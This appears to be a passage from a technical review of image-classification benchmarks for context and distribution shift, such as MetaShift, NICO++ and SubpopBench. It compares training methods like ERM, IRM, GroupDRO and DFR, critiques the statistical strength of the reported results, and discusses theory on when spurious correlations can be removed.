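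The conference version, *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), extends the comparison to MetaShift, the original NICO, and two WILDS datasets. NICO++ again has the highest covariate shift and the lowest concept shift of the nine datasets in the chart.

### How the estimates depend on the networks

PACS should have almost no concept shift in the strict sense, because a sketch of a dog and a photograph of one have the same correct label, yet its estimated M_max is 0.537. The estimate is high because a network trained on some styles makes many mistakes on others, and the method counts those mistakes as differences between labelling rules. Zhang and colleagues' measure of concept shift therefore largely reflects how badly a network generalises. The low figure for NICO++ may mainly show that a network trained from scratch generalises more easily across backgrounds than across styles.

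The figure also depends on the number of categories. VLCS has only five, so the researchers drew five random categories in each run, apparently for every dataset. Five random categories from NICO++, such as cars, tigers, wheat, phones and whales, are easy to tell apart. In another experiment, networks trained in the ordinary way from random weights on the full dataset reached only about 54% to 56% accuracy on new contexts. A network with an error rate of around 45% would disagree with a good target network far more often than the 19.2% in the table.

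Training can also fail to find the pair of networks with the largest difference in disagreement, which makes the estimate of M_cov too low. Zhang and colleagues note that M_cov is closely related to how well a classifier can tell training images from test images. With equal numbers of each, an M_cov of 0.338 corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + 0.338)/2, or about 67%. A well-trained network could probably separate photographs of grass from photographs of water much more reliably than that.

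Underestimating M_cov makes the lowest possible test error look too high. For PACS, the estimates imply a test error of at least 21.2% for a network with no training error, but ordinary training in DomainBed reached 85.5% accuracy, an error of 14.5%. The comparison is inexact because DomainBed trained on three styles instead of two, and the bound allows a lower test error if the training error is above zero. Still, the training error would have to be at least 6.7% for the two figures to agree. The estimates do not prove that no method can do better on PACS.

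A better search might make the bounds useless. If a network can separate the training and test images perfectly, M_cov is 1, and the bounds allow any error from zero to 100%. The finite-sample versions of the bounds are even looser, because they have extra terms that grow with the flexibility of the networks.

Starting from pretrained weights would change the estimates again. A network that has already learned what dogs look like in many settings would make fewer mistakes on the target images, so the same dataset would appear to have less concept shift. The reasons Yu and colleagues give for avoiding labelled ImageNet pretraining also favour the random weights that Zhang and colleagues used for M_cov, although the results may then apply poorly to the pretrained models people use in practice.

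The estimates are more useful for comparing datasets when the network, training schedule and number of categories are the same. Zhang and colleagues also considered the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which splits into a covariate part and a concept part, but rejected it because it is hard to estimate from a sample of images and less directly connected to a classifier's error.

They also expected a dataset with low concept shift to give more stable scores, and their results support this. When they repeated ordinary training with three random seeds, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.82 points on PACS, 0.57 on DomainNet and 0.10 on NICO++. Dataset size cannot be the only reason, since DomainNet has more than twice as many images as NICO++. Three seeds are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large enough to matter when comparing methods that are less than a point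 apart.

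## What MetaShift and NICO++ found about training methods

MetaShift and NICO++ test training methods on changes in an object's surroundings, which most of DomainBed's datasets do not. On MetaShift, Liang and Zou compared ordinary training (ERM) with IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN. They concluded that ERM does best when the shift is moderate and that the other methods usually beat it when the shift is large, though none of them is consistently the best. The conclusion is plausible, but parts of it are based on only a few images.

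### MetaShift's two-class tasks

Within each of the four tasks, only the tested class's training contexts change, and a larger graph distance d means they are further from the test context. In the cat-and-dog task, the training set always has 400 images. All five methods started from the same ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, and used DomainBed's code and default settings. For each task, the table shows accuracy at the smallest distance, then at the largest.

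| Training | Dogs with a shelf (129 images) | Trucks with an airplane (161) | Horses with a barn (140) | Cups with coffee (375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4% → 24.0% | 95.0% → 60.9% | 96.4% → 72.9% | 88.8% → 27.6% |
| IRM | 81.4% → 34.1% | 86.3% → 63.4% | 94.3% → 75.0% | 88.3% → 40.4% |
| GroupDRO | 83.7% → 26.4% | 90.1% → 66.5% | 93.6% → 74.3% | 82.9% → 30.3% |
| CORAL | 79.8% → 30.2% | 92.5% → 64.0% | 92.9% → 77.1% | 85.0% → 27.4% |
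| CDANN | 72.9% → 32.6% | 94.4% → 58.4% | 92.1% → 77.9% | 87.9% → 28.0% |

ERM came first in all four tasks at the smallest distance and last or second to last at the largest. Liang and Zou also ran a ten-class version of the cat-and-dog task, which added bears, birds, cows, elephants, horses, sheep, giraffes and zebras. Only the dogs' training contexts change, and the test again uses dogs with shelves. The next table shows how often another method beat ERM.

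| | Smallest distance | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four two-class tasks | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Ten-class task | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

In the two-class tasks, ERM had already lost its lead at the second distance, so "moderate" means only the mildest shift in each task. In the ten-class results, three methods beat ERM at the second distance, but only one did at the third. Liang and Zou describe these results as consistent with the two-class ones. Both sets show ERM leading at the smallest distance and no consistent winner overall, but the ten-class results don't support the claim that other methods typically win when the shift is large.

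### From percentages to images

At the smallest distance, ERM led by only a few images. It classified 109 of the 129 dog images correctly, compared with 108 for GroupDRO. It beat CDANN by one image on trucks, and IRM by three on horses and two on cups.

When two models are tested on the same images, the difference between their scores depends only on the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly. If the first model alone is right on b images and the second alone on c, the first leads by b − c images, with a standard error of about √(b + c). For example, if only ERM was right on seven of the dog images and only GroupDRO was right on six others, ERM would lead by one image, with a standard error of about 3.6.

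ERM came first in all four tasks, though in each one some other method came within three images of it. If all five methods were equally good, the probability of ERM coming first every time would be (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. Its average over the four tasks was also about four points higher than each of the other averages. ERM therefore probably has an advantage when the training and test contexts are similar.

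At the largest distance, the 14 wins out of 16 are weaker evidence than they seem, because each task has only one ERM score, which is used in four comparisons. One unlucky ERM training run could make all four other methods look better. Liang and Zou don't report the spread over repeated runs, but later tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the four cat-and-dog distances suggest that it can be large. In their paper, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, the standard deviation of ERM's score at d = 1.12 was 5.9 points.

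IRM has the strongest evidence of an improvement at the largest distance, where it correctly classified 13 more dog images than ERM, 4 more trucks, 3 more horses and about 48 more cups. Even if the two models had never recognised the same cup, they would have disagreed on about 255 cup images, which gives a standard error of 16. The lead of 48 is three times that, so the choice of test photographs probably doesn't explain it, though a lucky training run might.

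If the ten-class task uses the same 129 dogs for testing, ERM classified about eight more images correctly than IRM at the smallest distance. At the largest distance, CDANN classified about five more correctly than ERM, and IRM classified two or three more than ERM.

### Two problems with the design

The test set for each two-class task contains only one of the classes, so the accuracy on dogs with shelves is the model's recall for dogs, the share of dogs that it labels "dog". A model that labelled every photograph "dog" would score 100%. A score of 24.0% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was using the indoor setting as evidence of a cat.

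The published MetaShift test used only dogs, so it can't distinguish a model that recognises dogs better from one that answers "dog" more often. IRM's ten-point gain over ERM could come from either. A set of cats with shelves would have helped to separate the two explanations, and the MetaShift guide lists such a set among the files its code produces.

The other problem is that as d grows, the test context becomes less familiar and the setting also becomes a better predictor of the class in training. At d = 0.44, the training photographs show both animals indoors. At d = 1.43, they show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, so the setting predicts the class almost perfectly. ERM's 60-point drop therefore combines the effects of an unfamiliar context and a misleading one.

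The truck task suggests that the misleading link matters a good deal. Its largest distance, 1.52, is the largest in any of the four tasks, yet ERM still recognised 60.9% of the trucks. At that distance, the training trucks appear with traffic lights and dogs, and the training buses with clocks and traffic lights, so the shared traffic-light context weakens the link. But trucks may also be easier to recognise than dogs, and distances from different classes are hard to compare. A cleaner experiment would move the cats outdoors along with the dogs, which would increase the distance without strengthening the link.

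The same design makes it hard to credit the specialised methods' gains to their objectives. At d = 1.43, the training set has hardly any indoor dogs, so GroupDRO has no such group to upweight, and IRM and CORAL have no part of the data in which the link between setting and animal is weaker. Their extra terms may have helped in another way, such as by reducing overfitting.

### Cats outdoors and dogs indoors

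Training methods have more information to learn from in Liang and Zou's subpopulation test, because every group appears in the training data. Most of the 1,700 training photographs show cats indoors or dogs outdoors, while cats outdoors and dogs indoors make up 12%, 6% or 1%, depending on the experiment. The 576 test photographs are divided evenly among the four groups. There is also a ten-class version and a version built from COCO, with 3,000 training and 524 test photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

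| Version | Share of unusual combinations | ERM | Best other method | Methods ahead of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 12% | 71.5% | 75.0% (CDANN) | 2 of 4 |
| Two classes | 6% | 70.1% | 71.5% (IRM and GroupDRO) | 2 of 4 |
| Two classes | 1% | 56.2% | 62.5% (CDANN) | 3 of 4 |
| Ten classes | 12% | 64.6% | 68.5% (CDANN) | 1 of 4 |
| Ten classes | 6% | 63.8% | 66.9% (GroupDRO) | 1 of 4 |
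| Ten classes | 1% | 33.9% | 56.7% (CDANN) | 4 of 4 |
| COCO | 13% | 72.2% | 80.9% (CORAL) | 4 of 4 |
| COCO | 7% | 69.8% | 69.5% (CORAL) | 0 of 4 |
| COCO | 1% | 45.2% | 56.5% (CORAL) | 4 of 4 |

Liang and Zou write that the specialised methods typically beat ERM on the worst group. They did in 11 of 12 comparisons at the 1% share, but in only 10 of 24 at the higher shares. Many of the differences are small. CDANN's lead in the two-class version at 1% is nine images out of 144. The 23-point gap in the ten-class version is much harder to explain by chance. ERM had the highest average accuracy on the two-class version at 12%, by about two images out of 576, but not at 6% or 1%.

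These tests use DomainBed's version of ERM. Liang and Zou note that it implicitly shows the network more images from small domains than their share of the data. This probably helps on rare groups, so the other methods' gains might be larger when compared with ERM that minimizes a plain average of the loss.

Changing the training photographs improved accuracy more than changing the training method. In the two-class version, replacing 85 of the 1,700 photographs raised the share of unusual combinations (outdoor cats and indoor dogs) from 1% to 6%, and ERM's worst-group accuracy rose by 13.9 points. With the share at 1%, the best specialised method improved on ERM by 6.3 points. For someone who can find 85 such photographs, using them is probably a better first step than changing the method.

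### Which photographs help which

Liang and Zou also measured how training on one context affects performance on another. They took 48 subsets of cats and dogs, trained on 26 using 50 images from each, and kept the other 22 for testing on new contexts. After every training step, they recorded how much the loss changed on each evaluation subset and which subsets the images in that step came from. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each training subset helped or hurt performance on each evaluation subset.

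Training on indoor cats worsened results on indoor dogs, and vice versa, as one would expect if the network was using "indoors" as a cue. But results on "dog with animal", a mostly outdoor test subset, improved most with indoor training subsets such as "dog with sheet", and less with outdoor ones such as "dog with truck". Liang and Zou suggest that such conflicts force the network to learn features that work in other contexts. This would also explain why a few photographs of unusual combinations help so much.

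Some subsets contributed almost nothing to training. When Liang and Zou removed "cat with faucet" and "dog with frisbee" from the training data, the model still classified 98.1% and 96.6% of them correctly, so they were probably too easy to improve it much. The regression estimates are rough because each one is an average effect over training and the subsets overlap.

### NICO++

NICO++ provides much larger test sets. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on six of the ten common contexts and tested them on the other four. The test contexts were sand, winter, outdoor and darkness in the first split, and autumn, winter, darkness and dim light in the second. Every category appears in every context, so these splits mainly test how models handle unfamiliar contexts rather than misleading ones.

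The researchers also ran two tests in which each category has its own mix of contexts. For every category, two contexts dominate the training set and 12 others contribute 50 images each. In the "random" test, a context that dominates one category in training can appear with a different category in the test set, where it is misleading. The "compositional" test prevents this by excluding the dominant contexts from the test set.

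The last row of the table shows results for an ordinary network trained on other photographs from the test contexts. Zhang and colleagues call this network the oracle, but it differs from DomainBed's oracle, which uses the test domain only to choose settings.

| Method | Uses context labels in training | First split | Second split | Random | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.2% | 78.0% |
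| SWAD | No | 79.5% | 79.8% | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| EoA | No | 79.3% | 80.8% | 76.2% | 79.6% |
| StableNet | No | 78.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| JiGen | No | 79.1% | 79.6% | 75.4% | 78.8% |
| CORAL | Yes | 79.1% | 80.7% | n/a | n/a |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 77.6% | 79.2% | n/a | n/a |
| IRM | Yes | 68.3% | 70.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Trained on the test contexts | No | 85.6% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 86.2% |

On the first split, the best method, SWAD, scored 2.0 points higher than ERM, about a quarter of the 8.1-point gap between ERM and the network trained on the test contexts. On the second, EoA scored 1.6 points higher than ERM, or 22% of a 7.1-point gap. These shares are approximate because the network in the last row isn't an upper limit. It used ordinary training and could probably have done better with SWAD.

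The gains are small but probably not due to chance. Over three random seeds on NICO++, the standard deviations for ERM, SWAD, EoA and CORAL were all below 0.2 points. GroupDRO differed from ERM by about 0.1 points or less, which is too little to be meaningful. IRM's nine-point drop resembles its result in DomainBed, where it fell furthest behind ERM on DomainNet, another dataset with many classes.

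SWAD came first on the first split and EoA on the second, and neither uses context labels. SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. EoA averages weights in a similar way and combines the predictions of several networks. Their gains must come from steadier training rather than from information about the photographs' contexts. CORAL, which does use the labels, was 0.45 points behind SWAD on the first split and 0.1 points behind EoA on the second. The labels therefore seem to have some value, but no more than weight averaging.

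StableNet weights the training images to make the network's features less correlated with one another. It beat ERM by 3.2 points in the random test, the largest gain of any method, but by only 0.2 in the compositional test. This makes sense if the method helps mainly by weakening a misleading link between context and category. With up to 24,000 test images in the random test and 16,000 in the compositional one, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the difference between the two gains is unlikely to be noise in the test set.

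Averages also don't show differences between contexts. In the first split, ERM did worst on outdoor photographs, at 73.3%. RSC, another DomainBed method, reached 76.7% on them and CORAL reached 74.7%. On sand, CORAL was 2.6 percentage points ahead of RSC.

### Rankings at different shift sizes

Other experiments also show that the best method depends on how large the shift is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) compared ERM with more than 20 other methods on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of noise. Like several other methods, ERM did well with weak noise and badly with strong noise. Some methods were much better than ERM with strong noise but much worse otherwise. With the strongest noise, ERM did worst and a method called CAD did best, although both were highly accurate on clean digits.

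Maps of the image regions the two networks relied on suggest a reason. The network trained with ERM had learned small local details, which predict the digit very well until the noise destroys them. The background in a photograph can work the same way. In the earlier dogs-and-cats example, the background rule beat the shape rule until the shift became large enough.

These results support the idea only indirectly because noise is a synthetic corruption. Liu and colleagues used MetaShift's photographs, so their evidence is more direct. Their table lists worst-group accuracy for ERM and six methods that need no context labels.

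| Method | d = 0.44 | d = 0.71 | d = 1.12 | d = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.8% | 75.8% | 61.9% | 52.6% |
| CVaR DRO | 77.8% | 72.5% | 65.1% | 54.7% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 73.9% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| GALS | 74.8% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 50.0% |
| JTT | 76.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 53.0% |
| CnC | 81.1% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 49.6% |
| SupER | 79.8% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 71.4% |

CnC was the best method at the smallest distance (d = 0.44) and the worst at the largest (d = 1.43). With SupER excluded, ERM beat four of the other five methods at d = 0.44 and all five at d = 0.71, but lost to all five at d = 1.12 and to three at d = 1.43. This fits the pattern in Liang and Zou's two-class tasks fairly well.

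SupER, the researchers' own method, uses extra information from CLIP, a model trained on web data. CLIP finds the parts of an image that match a broad label such as "bird", and the method discards features from the rest. SupER's advantage over ERM grew from 1 point at the smallest distance (d = 0.44) to 19 points at the largest, so testing only at the smallest distance would have shown little benefit.

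A model that does well on a large shift can still do poorly on a small one. In the digit study, adding strongly rotated digits to the training set could lower accuracy on slightly rotated ones. Training on strong noise did not have this effect, so the result depends on the kind of shift as well as its size.

### Different tests called MetaShift

At d = 1.43, ERM scored 52.6% in Liu and colleagues' test and 24.0% in Liang and Zou's, although both papers use the same name and the same distances. Other papers' versions of the test differ even more. *Discover and Cure* (2023) tests on cats as well as dogs, and several later papers have adopted its version. *LADDER* (2024) uses an "unmixed" indoor and outdoor version, in which each animal appears in its usual setting only in training. *$A^2$* (2026) has an eight-class version called MetaShift Animals.

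| Version | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, shelves | Cats on sofas and beds; dogs in one of four pairs of contexts; 400 in all | 129 dogs with shelves |
| *Discover and Cure* | Cats on sofas and beds, dogs with benches and bikes; 1,123 in all | 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves |
| Liang and Zou, indoor and outdoor | 1,700 cats and dogs, 1% to 12% of them in the unusual setting | 576, balanced |
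| Unmixed, as in *LADDER* | Cats indoors and dogs outdoors only | Cats outdoors and dogs indoors only |
| MetaShift Animals | Eight kinds of animal | The same animals with different context tags |

Even descriptions of the same version can differ. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) gives the four original distances but lists only three pairs of contexts for the dogs. Two of those pairs include "beach", which is not in any of the original pairs.

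Scores vary greatly between versions. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used the *Discover and Cure* version and reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.1% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, so the network recognised at least 64.1% of the dogs with shelves. In Liang and Zou's test with the same benches and bikes, ERM recognised 35.7%. The newer test used a larger network and almost three times as many training images, which suggests that much of the original failure came from the experiment's small scale.

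The newer version includes cats, so it no longer measures only recall for dogs. But its 81 validation photographs also show cats and dogs with shelves, so tuning a method on them uses information about the test context. DFR, which even retrains the network's last layer on these photographs, reached 72.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for GroupDRO. DDB, which adds generated images to the training set, reached 81.2%. The validation set has only 34 cats, so choosing settings by worst-group accuracy is also very noisy.

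Some of MetaShift's labels are also wrong. *SwordBench* (2026) left the dataset out of its benchmark after a manual check of the cat and dog photographs found several that did not show the animal or object in the label, including some in the shelf, sofa, bed and bike subsets. The paper gives no error rate, but when two methods differ by only one or two images, a couple of wrong labels could reverse their order.

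The name NICO++ can also be ambiguous. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses it for a subset with only foxes and wolves. The training photographs come from four contexts, and the 649 test photographs show the animals in autumn or in dim light. Telling two animals apart is a very different task from choosing among 80 categories, so scores on the two versions can't be compared.

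## Which kinds of context shift training methods can correct

The largest shifts in MetaShift combined an unfamiliar context with a misleading one, so the results could not show which of the two a training method had helped with. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) evaluated each type of shift separately. They trained more than 10,000 models for their benchmark, SubpopBench, which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images and text. They concluded that current methods can correct a misleading link between context and class, or a shortage of one class, but do little for rare contexts and nothing for contexts absent from training. The evidence for what these methods can correct is stronger than the evidence for what they cannot.

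### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues use "attribute" for any labelled property other than the class, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient. They divide an image x into core features, x_core, which belong to the object, and an attribute a. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of class y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

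The three factors are the evidence from the object, the evidence from the attribute, and how common the class is. In the earlier collection, 440 of the 500 dogs were outdoors and 440 of the 500 cats were indoors. If an animal is so blurred that its shape fits a dog and a cat equally well, the first factor is 1 and the third is 0.5. An outdoor setting makes the second factor 0.88/0.5 = 1.76, so the probability of "dog" is 1 × 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88, the same as before. If half the dogs and half the cats were outdoors, the second factor would be 1.

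The four types of shift change different parts of the formula:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with one class in the training data but not in the test data.
- In attribute imbalance, an attribute is rare in training, whatever the class, but as common as the others in testing.
- In class imbalance, a class is rare in training but not in testing.
- In attribute generalisation, the test data contain attributes that training lacked.

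The researchers measure the first three using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is largest when all values are equally common. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of values scales it to between 0 and 1. The mutual information between attribute A and class Y is I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y). Its normalised form, 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The table shows these measures for four invented training sets of 1,000 photographs.

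| Type of shift | Dogs outdoors / indoors | Cats outdoors / indoors | Mutual information | Entropy of setting | Entropy of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 440 / 60 | 60 / 440 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute imbalance | 450 / 50 | 450 / 50 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Class imbalance | 450 / 450 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Unseen attribute (tested on beaches) | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

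The numbers cannot detect the last type, so the researchers simply check whether the test set has a group that training lacked.

Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, has by far the strongest spurious correlation of the datasets with attribute labels, with a mutual information of 0.67. It also has some class imbalance, with an entropy of 0.78. Mutual information is only 0.13 for MetaShift's cats and dogs and 0.04 for NICO++, but NICO++ includes unseen combinations of class and context. These measures use only the labels and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, do not show how easily a network can detect the attribute in the image.

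### Results on four image tests

Every method, including ERM, was tried with 16 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, and the setting that did best on validation images was rerun with three random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy when attributes are unlabelled in both the training and validation sets. Methods that normally use groups, such as GroupDRO, use classes instead in this case.

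| Method | What it does without attribute labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ | Backgrounds challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimises the average loss | 69.1% | 82.1% | 35.0% | 76.8% |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the class with the higher loss | 73.1% | 83.1% | 31.1% | 76.4% |
| JTT | Trains twice, with more weight on the first model's mistakes | 71.2% | 82.6% | 30.6% | 77.0% |
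| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images | 77.5% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 76.9% |
| CRT | Retrains the last layer on class-balanced samples | 76.3% | 83.1% | 33.3% | 78.2% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on validation images | 89.0% | 81.4% | 38.0% | 74.4% |

All five methods beat ERM on Waterbirds, but none beats it by much elsewhere. These results fit the researchers' conclusion, though three features of the tests weaken the evidence on rare and unseen contexts.

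On the backgrounds challenge, which pastes objects onto backgrounds from random classes, three methods that weight images by the size of their class scored exactly the same as ERM. The nine classes are equally common in training, so every image got the same weight, which made the three methods identical to ERM. The backgrounds have no attribute labels, so the only groups are the classes themselves. The test therefore shows that rebalancing classes cannot help with unseen backgrounds, but it doesn't show whether a method with information about the background would help.

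Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is very noisy. SubpopBench divides the dataset into 360 groups (60 classes in six contexts), each with at most 50 test images. ERM's average accuracy is about 84%. Even if its true accuracy were 84% in every group, the lowest of the 360 measured accuracies would probably be below 70% by chance. One method scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images, so its worst group must have fewer than 50.

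The worst group in MetaShift also seems to be small. Several methods each got the same score in all three runs, at 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6%, which match 53, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 65. If the group has 65 images, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and the 0.7-point difference between ERM and DFR is smaller than the effect of one image.

Group labels help more on Waterbirds than on MetaShift. ReWeight gives rare groups more weight in the loss. Its score rose from 71.9% to 86.9% on Waterbirds, and from 83.1% to 85.6% on MetaShift, when it could use groups instead of classes. The higher scores are optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their accuracy on the worst test group, to find the best each method could do.

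A later method that uses group labels has added little on MetaShift. SCER, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compares the average features of the groups. Its loss penalises classifier weights that line up with the difference between dogs indoors and dogs outdoors, and rewards weights that line up with the difference between dogs and cats in the same setting. SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on MetaShift, where GroupDRO with group labels had reached 85.6%. Park and colleagues took their ERM figures for both datasets from SubpopBench instead of tuning ERM again alongside their own method.

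### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. It keeps the network's features and uses held-out images to fit a new last layer, which turns those features into class scores. If waterbirds and landbirds each appear equally often on land and water in those images, the background doesn't help the new layer tell them apart. The original network can learn features for both the bird and the background, so DFR only needs to change how much weight each gets.

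In its original form, DFR uses group labels to balance the held-out images. The version that reached 89.0% on Waterbirds balanced only the classes, but the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced. Retraining on those images therefore teaches the last layer to ignore the background, even without background labels.

A comparison across datasets supports this explanation. CRT also retrains only the last layer but draws its images from the skewed training set. The last column shows DFR with group labels, using models chosen on the test set.

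| Dataset | ERM | CRT | DFR, classes balanced | DFR, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 90.4% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% | 85.4% |

On Waterbirds, switching to validation images accounts for 12.7 of the 19.9 points that DFR gains over ERM, and group labels add only two more. On CelebA, where blond men are rare, group labels add almost 17 points.

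The published averages also show that the datasets are split differently. On Waterbirds, each method's accuracy is the same whether averaged over groups or over classes, as expected if the test set splits each class evenly between backgrounds. On MetaShift, the two averages for ERM are 89.3% and 91.2% respectively, so the test set is still skewed, and the validation set probably is too. The balanced backgrounds therefore probably explain most of the gain on Waterbirds. Repeating the experiment with a skewed validation set would show whether they do.

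Anyone who wants the same gain in practice needs a balanced set of held-out images, and collecting one usually means labelling the contexts first.

### Is the problem in the features or in the last layer?

Yang and colleagues also trained the network's features and last layer separately, using ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or reweighting for each. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

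| Main type of shift | Features rebalanced | Last layer rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, ERM had already learned useful features, but the last layer combined them badly. This agrees with the BREEDS experiment, in which retraining the last layer restored most of the accuracy lost on new subclasses. However, that retraining used labelled images of the new subclasses, which are unavailable when a context is unseen.

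Yang and colleagues conclude from the second row that rare attributes require better features. A gain of 1.1 points, averaged over very different datasets, is weak evidence for such a general claim. Changing the pretraining had a larger effect. With ordinary fine-tuning and no attribute labels, a vision transformer's worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was 33.3% after pretraining on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and 50.0% after pretraining on its larger version with about 21,000. The small groups make these figures imprecise too, but Waterbirds showed a similar rise, from 49.4% to 69.9%.

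### Choosing a model without group labels

A training method that can produce a good model may still yield a worse one if the researcher stops training at the wrong step. Yang and colleagues tested stopping rules for cases where the validation images have class labels but no attribute labels. They measured how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that picks the best step on the test set.

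| Dataset | Loss when choosing by overall accuracy | Loss when choosing by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| Waterbirds | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| NICO++ | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| MetaShift | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Backgrounds challenge | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average of six featured datasets | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Worst-class accuracy is a surprisingly good guide, but much of its advantage comes from class imbalance. In CheXpert, one class makes up about 90% of the images, so a model that always predicts that class has about 90% overall accuracy but zero worst-class accuracy. Worst-class accuracy also works well when the rarest group belongs to the rarer class, as with waterbirds on land and blond men.

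Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy can fail when the classes are balanced. Of the two invented cat-and-dog models described earlier, the one that relies on the background scores 90.8% on both dogs and cats when the validation images have the training set's proportions, and the other scores 89%. Choosing by either worst-class or overall accuracy therefore picks the model that relies on the background. The small difference between the two rules on MetaShift fits this example.

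Selecting for worst-group accuracy can also lower precision. When a method gives the rare label more readily, it finds more of the rare class but also produces more false positives. On CelebA, GroupDRO with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lowest precision for either class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. About 38 of every 100 people given the less reliable label were now mislabeled, compared with 24 before. Yang and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, though their Waterbirds results are a partial exception, since DFR with group labels raised both worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision.

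### Several shifts at once

Real image collections often change in more than one way. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, built such cases from datasets with several labelled attributes. In one set of simple drawings, where the class is the shape, the training set might contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, and leave out one background colour that appears in the test set. This combines a spurious correlation between shape and object colour with an unseen background colour. The test set contains every combination of attributes equally often.

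The study covers spurious correlations, attributes that occur at uneven rates, unseen attributes, and all their combinations. Its 168 pairs of training and test data come from five datasets, each with 33 versions, and three real collections from WILDS. Across 26 methods and more than 100,000 models, two or three shifts together were usually harder than one. When one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference.

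Jeon and colleagues also report that a method that helps with one type of shift tends to help with the others. This seems to contradict SubpopBench, but the two studies tested different kinds of methods. Most methods in SubpopBench change how much each group or class counts, which has an effect only when the proportions are uneven. In Jeon and colleagues' study, the best overall results came from simple data augmentation, such as random changes of colour and geometry, which changes the features a network learns. The studies also score methods differently, and average accuracy over all combinations can rise while accuracy on the worst group stays the same.

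Augmentation is the easiest of the successful approaches to apply because it needs no labels for the context. Its success may depend on which attributes the researchers chose. Random colour changes should help when the misleading attribute is a colour, just as AugMix helped most with corruptions that resembled its own operations, but they do not change a dog's setting from a garden to a shelf. The researchers tuned hyperparameters on validation images with the same skew as the training set, which can favour models that use the misleading attribute.

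### When the data can reveal a misleading link

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when methods such as IRM can find the features whose relation to the label is the same in every data source. In its model, each image has useful features, whose relation to the label never changes, and misleading features, which equal the label times a number μ, plus noise. The value of μ can differ between sources. If it is the same in all of them, no amount of data can separate the two kinds of feature, because neither kind's relation to the label changes between sources. This generalizes the earlier case in which the background was equally reliable in both collections.

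When μ does vary, the number of images needed from each source is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E γ²)

where d is the number of features, k the number of useful ones, E the number of sources, and γ the size of the variation in the misleading link. Suppose there are four useful features and one misleading one, so that k(d − k) = 4. Two sources with γ = 0.4 give 4/(2 × 0.16) = 12.5, and eight sources with γ = 0.1 give 4/(8 × 0.01) = 50. The eight similar sources need four times as many images each and sixteen times as many in total. The researchers recommend looking for more varied sources before collecting more images from similar ones.

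The formula depends on strong assumptions, namely that relations are linear, features are normally distributed, and the variation reaches every misleading direction. The main guarantee therefore needs at least one more source than there are misleading features. A photograph's background may contain hundreds of such features, while most datasets have only a handful of sources. Fewer sources can be enough if the misleading features vary together in a simple way.

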